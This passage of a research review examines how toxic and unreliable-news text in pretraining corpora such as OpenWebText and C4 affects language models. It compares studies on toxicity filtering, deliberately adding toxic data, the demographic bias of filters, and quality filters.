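None of these later studies repeats the count of OpenWebText documents that came from unreliable sites or from banned and quarantined subreddits, but the Reddit study allows a rough comparison for news sites. About 7.7% of its links to rated sites went to unreliable ones, compared with the 12% that Gehman and colleagues give for documents found in both corpora. The lower figure is unsurprising, since Hanley and Durumeric counted only sites rated Low or Very Low as unreliable, while the 2020 study also included Mixed. But the Reddit figure also covers a later period, includes repeated links and has no karma threshold. About a fifth of the unreliable links came from r/TheNewsFeed, and many of those might not have reached 3 karma.

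A proper recount would need only the document addresses, current lists of sites and subreddits, and an archive of Reddit posts, so Perspective's closure does not prevent one. The archive may be the hardest of these to get. Both studies used Pushshift, which has been outside Reddit's terms of service since April 2023.

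## What the finding means for choosing training text

Gehman and colleagues turned to the two corpora partly because one of their experiments had worked surprisingly well. They took the smallest version of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, and continued its pretraining on about 150,000 OpenWebText documents. One copy of the model received the 2% of documents with the lowest toxicity scores, and another received the 2% with the highest. They then had each model write 25 passages of up to 20 tokens, with and without a prompt. The table gives the chance that at least one of the 25 scored 0.5 or higher for toxicity:

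| Model | No prompt | Non-toxic prompt | Toxic prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.88 |
| After the least toxic documents | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.59 |
| After the most toxic documents | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.96 |

These are large changes for so little extra training. A 0.33 chance of at least one toxic passage in 25 means that about 1.6% of single passages were toxic. By the same calculation, the rate without a prompt fell to 0.4% after training on the least toxic documents and rose to 10% after training on the most toxic ones. Both models still predicted ordinary WebText almost as well as before. However, the researchers used Perspective both to choose the documents and to score the output, so the model trained on the least toxic documents may partly have learned to avoid words that Perspective penalises.

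Gehman and colleagues also tested Salesforce's CTRL, which has settings for different kinds of text. In its Wikipedia setting, CTRL had a 0.44 chance of producing a toxic passage after a non-toxic prompt, compared with 0.48 for GPT-2. The setting is only a label in front of the prompt, and CTRL also learned from OpenWebText and books, although Gehman and colleagues describe the setting as trained on just Wikipedia. The result therefore shows that asking for Wikipedia's style gives little protection. It doesn't show that the choice of training text is unimportant, because a model trained only on Wikipedia might behave differently.

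These results don't isolate the effect of the 2.1% of OpenWebText documents that Perspective rated toxic. The second model's extra training used only such documents, whereas training on the whole corpus mixes them with the other 98% of documents. The low-scoring set is also much less toxic than OpenWebText would be without its toxic documents, since no document in the set scored above 0.032. A direct test would compare models trained on the full corpus, on the corpus without its toxic documents, and on the corpus without the same number of randomly chosen documents.

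### What the researchers recommended

Gehman and colleagues asked the makers of training corpora to publish the original text along with its web addresses, timestamps and platform metadata. The researchers had been unable to trace most of WebText because they lacked the addresses.

They also questioned selecting text by its popularity on Reddit, because this lets one website's users decide whose language a model learns. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues cite 2016 figures that put Reddit's users at 71% male and 59% aged 18 to 29. They also found that 1% of the domains in OpenWebText supply 75% of its documents, with the BBC and the *Guardian* at the top.

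The third recommendation was to be careful when filtering out toxic text. Because of Perspective's dialect bias, a filter based on it could remove text by Black authors and make the model worse at handling such text.

### Tests of removing toxic text

In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) tested how much removing training examples from OpenWebText reduces a model's toxicity. They trained Pythia-160M, a small open model, on a billion tokens of the corpus. To find the examples that contributed most to toxic output, they used influence functions, which estimate how much each training example raises the probability of a given output. They then deleted these examples and retrained the model from scratch. Removing up to 10% of the examples reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half reduced it by 33% but raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 21%.

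The method probably removed many of the wrong documents. Coalson and colleagues found that the documents it ranked highest often contained a lot of ordinary words and punctuation unrelated to toxicity. The test therefore shows that the method is bad at finding harmful text, but it is weaker evidence about the effect of removing openly abusive documents.

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, tested a conventional toxicity filter, which removes documents above a chosen Perspective score. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on differently filtered versions of C4 and then fine-tuned them on question-answering tasks and on recognising toxic text. Stricter filters gave less toxic output, but also models that were worse at recognising toxicity. Question answering suffered too:

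| Documents removed | Text remaining | Change in question answering |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0 |
| Score above 0.95 | 98% | +0.2% |
| Score above 0.9 | 95% | −0.7% |
| Score above 0.7 | 86% | −1.2% |
| Score above 0.5 | 76% | −2.0% |
| Score above 0.3 | 61% | −2.7% |
| Score below 0.06 | 92% | +1.7% |

The inverse filter in the last row, which removes the least toxic documents, gave the best toxicity recognition on every test set. Longpre and colleagues note that the losses in question answering may come partly from training on less text.

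The 0.5 filter removed 24% of C4, while only 2.1% of OpenWebText documents reached that score in 2020. The corpora differ, but a gap this large suggests that the two teams scored long documents differently. For OpenWebText, the 0.95 row is probably the most relevant, because that filter removed 2% of the text and question answering did not get worse. The trade-off that Longpre and colleagues describe mainly affects filters that remove much more.

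They also trained a model on The Pile without its "OpenWeb" portion, the pages linked from Reddit, which make up about 7% of the corpus. On non-toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, their measure of toxic output fell from 45.4% to 42.1%. Performance fell by 1.5% on toxicity recognition and by 1.4% on question answering. Even removing the whole source therefore changed the model only modestly. Removing Wikipedia raised toxic output to 49.4%.

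### Adding toxic text on purpose

Developers usually train a model further after pretraining to make it behave well, so the toxicity of the raw model may not matter much. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether toxic pretraining text makes this later training easier. They trained Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on a fixed amount of C4 plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. They raised the 4chan share from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points and trained each version twice.

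Their reasoning concerns how a network stores concepts. A model has more concepts to represent than dimensions to represent them in, so some must share. If each concept i has a direction vᵢ of length 1, its entanglement is its greatest overlap with any other concept:

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, over all j ≠ i

An entanglement value of 0 means that a concept has its own direction, and a value near 1 means that changing the concept also changes something else. When Li and colleagues added more examples of rare patterns in very small test models, those patterns became less entangled. They expected the same of toxicity in Olmo, and simple classifiers did detect toxic text somewhat more accurately from the internal activity of the model trained with 4chan data.

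Before any correction, more 4chan meant more toxic output. On RealToxicityPrompts, average toxicity on a scale from 0 to 100 rose from 31 with no 4chan to 46 with 10%. The order reversed after correction. One of the methods they tried was direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers:

| 4chan share | RealToxicityPrompts after DPO | ToxiGen after DPO |
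|---|---|---|
| 0% | 29.7 | 38.9 |
| 5% | 19.9 | 33.9 |
| 10% | 13.0 | 27.5 |
| 15% | 13.2 | 26.9 |
| 20% | 16.0 | 29.3 |

ToxiGen tests models with statements about minority groups. The best share of toxic training text was about 10% on the first test and 15% on the second, and toxicity rose again above those levels. Li and colleagues also tried steering, which shifts the model's internal activity away from toxicity as it writes, and the best share was again around 10%. They advise developers to find the right share by experiment, since it may differ for other models.

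The steering results are less one-sided than the DPO results. Strong steering makes a model worse at predicting normal text, so a fair comparison uses versions whose predictions worsened by about the same amount. The model without 4chan data scored 13.3 on RealToxicityPrompts with strong steering. The 10% 4chan model scored 14.3 with medium steering, which worsened its predictions by a similar amount. On ToxiGen, the 10% model was still much less toxic, scoring 8.2 against 19.8.

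Filtering OpenWebText also differs from what the experiment tested. Li and colleagues added concentrated abuse to a corpus that its makers had already cleaned, though not completely. OpenWebText's toxic documents are mostly borderline, and removing them could have a much smaller effect in either direction.

### Is it the toxicity or the lost text?

Filtering out toxic text also makes the corpus smaller. In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) separated the effects of these two changes. They used a small BERT-like model trained on the BabyLM corpus, which contains about 100 million words of children's books, subtitles, Wikipedia and similar text. Classifiers marked 3.39% of the corpus's sentences as toxic or hateful. Removing these sentences significantly reduced the model's bias and slightly reduced its language performance. Removing the same number of harmless sentences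 reduced performance by about as much, but reduced bias much less.

This is the control that the 2020 experiment lacked, and it shows that a share of toxic text close to OpenWebText's can affect a model's bias, measured as how often the model prefers a stereotyped sentence to its opposite. However, the study did not measure toxic output, and its BERT-like model learns mainly by filling in gaps, so the result may not carry over to GPT-2. Trhlik and colleagues also had a larger language model rewrite the toxic sentences, which slightly improved performance but reduced bias surprisingly little. They suspect that the rewriting introduced the larger model's biases.

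O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, suggest that filtering suppresses precise knowledge, such as facts relevant to biological weapons, better than it suppresses tendencies such as toxicity. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, point to a related difference. A model trained without medical text can easily identify such text as unfamiliar, but most of the words in a toxic sentence will have appeared in its training data in harmless contexts.

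### Selecting text by source

Toxicity filters let polite falsehoods through. Quality filters, which keep text that resembles a chosen sample of good text, might seem more promising against unreliable news. Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt GPT-3's quality filter from its published description. It is a simple classifier that learns which words and phrases separate the good sample from random Common Crawl pages. OpenAI's good sample included WebText, so Reddit's voters helped define good text for a much larger corpus. The rebuilt filter's good sample was equal amounts of OpenWebText, Wikipedia and books.

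To test whether this filter selects for accurate news, Gururangan and colleagues scored 9,900 articles from sites with high factual ratings and 7,700 from sites with low ones. The ratings came from the list by Baly and colleagues that the 2020 study also used. The scores of the two groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.085). With samples this large, that p-value means that the share of articles passing the filter would differ by at most about two percentage points between the groups, whatever the cut-off score. This is unsurprising, because unreliable sites often copy the style of ordinary news and the classifier is given only the wording.

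The filter was more sensitive to a writer's background. Gururangan and colleagues applied it to 910,000 articles from American high school newspapers, and articles from larger schools in wealthier, more educated and more urban areas scored higher on average. Each factor had a modest effect, and together they explained only about 14% of the variation between schools. Subject mattered more, with opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the election scoring 35 percentage points higher than pieces about food.

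Quality filters can counteract toxicity filters. Longpre and colleagues found that their quality filter improved most question-answering results but made the models produce more toxic text. Books may partly explain this, since they rank high for quality but also contain plenty of swearing and sex.

A developer who wants to train on less news from unreliable sources would have to select text by website, which requires the web addresses that Gehman and colleagues asked corpus makers to publish. Selecting by website would still miss text that outsiders add to reputable sites. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that a small share of text planted in web comments would survive crawling and filtering.

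### Whose text the filters remove

In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) tested two word lists and two classifiers that developers use to filter pretraining text. They used sentences from about 103,000 Common Crawl documents and conclude that such filters disproportionately flag mentions of transgender people, women and Central Americans. In the clearest case, a list of sexual vocabulary used to filter C4 flagged 77% of sentences mentioning transgender people, compared with 49% for cisgender people, and 61% of sentences mentioning women, compared with 47% for men.

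These percentages cover only sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged, so they do not give the chance that a filter removes an ordinary sentence about a transgender person. The pattern also varies between filters. One filter, a list of slurs, flagged transgender mentions slightly less often than cisgender ones. The audit concerns the people a sentence mentions, who may not have written it.

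Two annotators also read 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those the filters flagged. Stranisci and colleagues chose many of the sentences because the systems disagreed on them, so this is not an error rate for the filters in normal use. But it suggests that a human reader would keep much of the text the filters remove.

### The arguments for removing and keeping toxic text

Removing toxic text changes the model before anyone adds safety training, which matters for open models because their users can undo that training. Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which even well-meant fine-tuning largely removed the effects of safety training. Filtering may also do little harm to a model's abilities, since removing the most toxic 2% of C4 did not hurt question answering.

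The benefit of filtering out toxic documents may also be small. Removing all of The Pile's Reddit-linked pages, a much larger set than the toxic pages alone, lowered toxic output by only about three percentage points. The filter's mistakes would also affect some groups of people more than others. A developer could reduce these mistakes by removing only the documents that score highest for toxicity and reading a sample of them first, but this would reduce toxic output even less.

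The case for keeping toxic text is that a model needs examples of abuse to recognise it, and that Li and colleagues' models ended up less toxic because they had seen more of it. Researchers also used toxic text, taken from Reddit communities banned for abuse, to build HateBERT, one of the classifiers in the 2026 audit. More generally, *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) finds that language models can perform best when their training data is not filtered at all.

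But Li and colleagues' result depends on someone correcting the model afterwards, because the raw model is more toxic. They also showed the benefit only in models with a billion parameters. Teaching a model to recognize abusive text is also a weak reason to keep everything, because a developer can train a separate classifier on that text without putting it in the main model's corpus.

Coalson and colleagues avoid part of this dispute by keeping the toxic documents but training the model to assign low probability to the most harmful passages, which made up at most 2% of all tokens. This reduced toxicity by up to ten times compared with ordinary training, far more than deleting documents had. The method still relies on a toxicity classifier to choose its examples, so it could miss harmful text that the classifier fails to detect.

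There is much less evidence for or against removing unreliable news. None of these experiments removed documents because of their site's rating or the subreddit that shared them. A model trained without such documents might state fewer falsehoods, or it might become worse at recognising falsehoods, as happened with toxicity. Researchers could test this on OpenWebText because its makers kept the web addresses. The test could take modest compute, since Coalson and colleagues needed only a billion tokens for each of their training runs.
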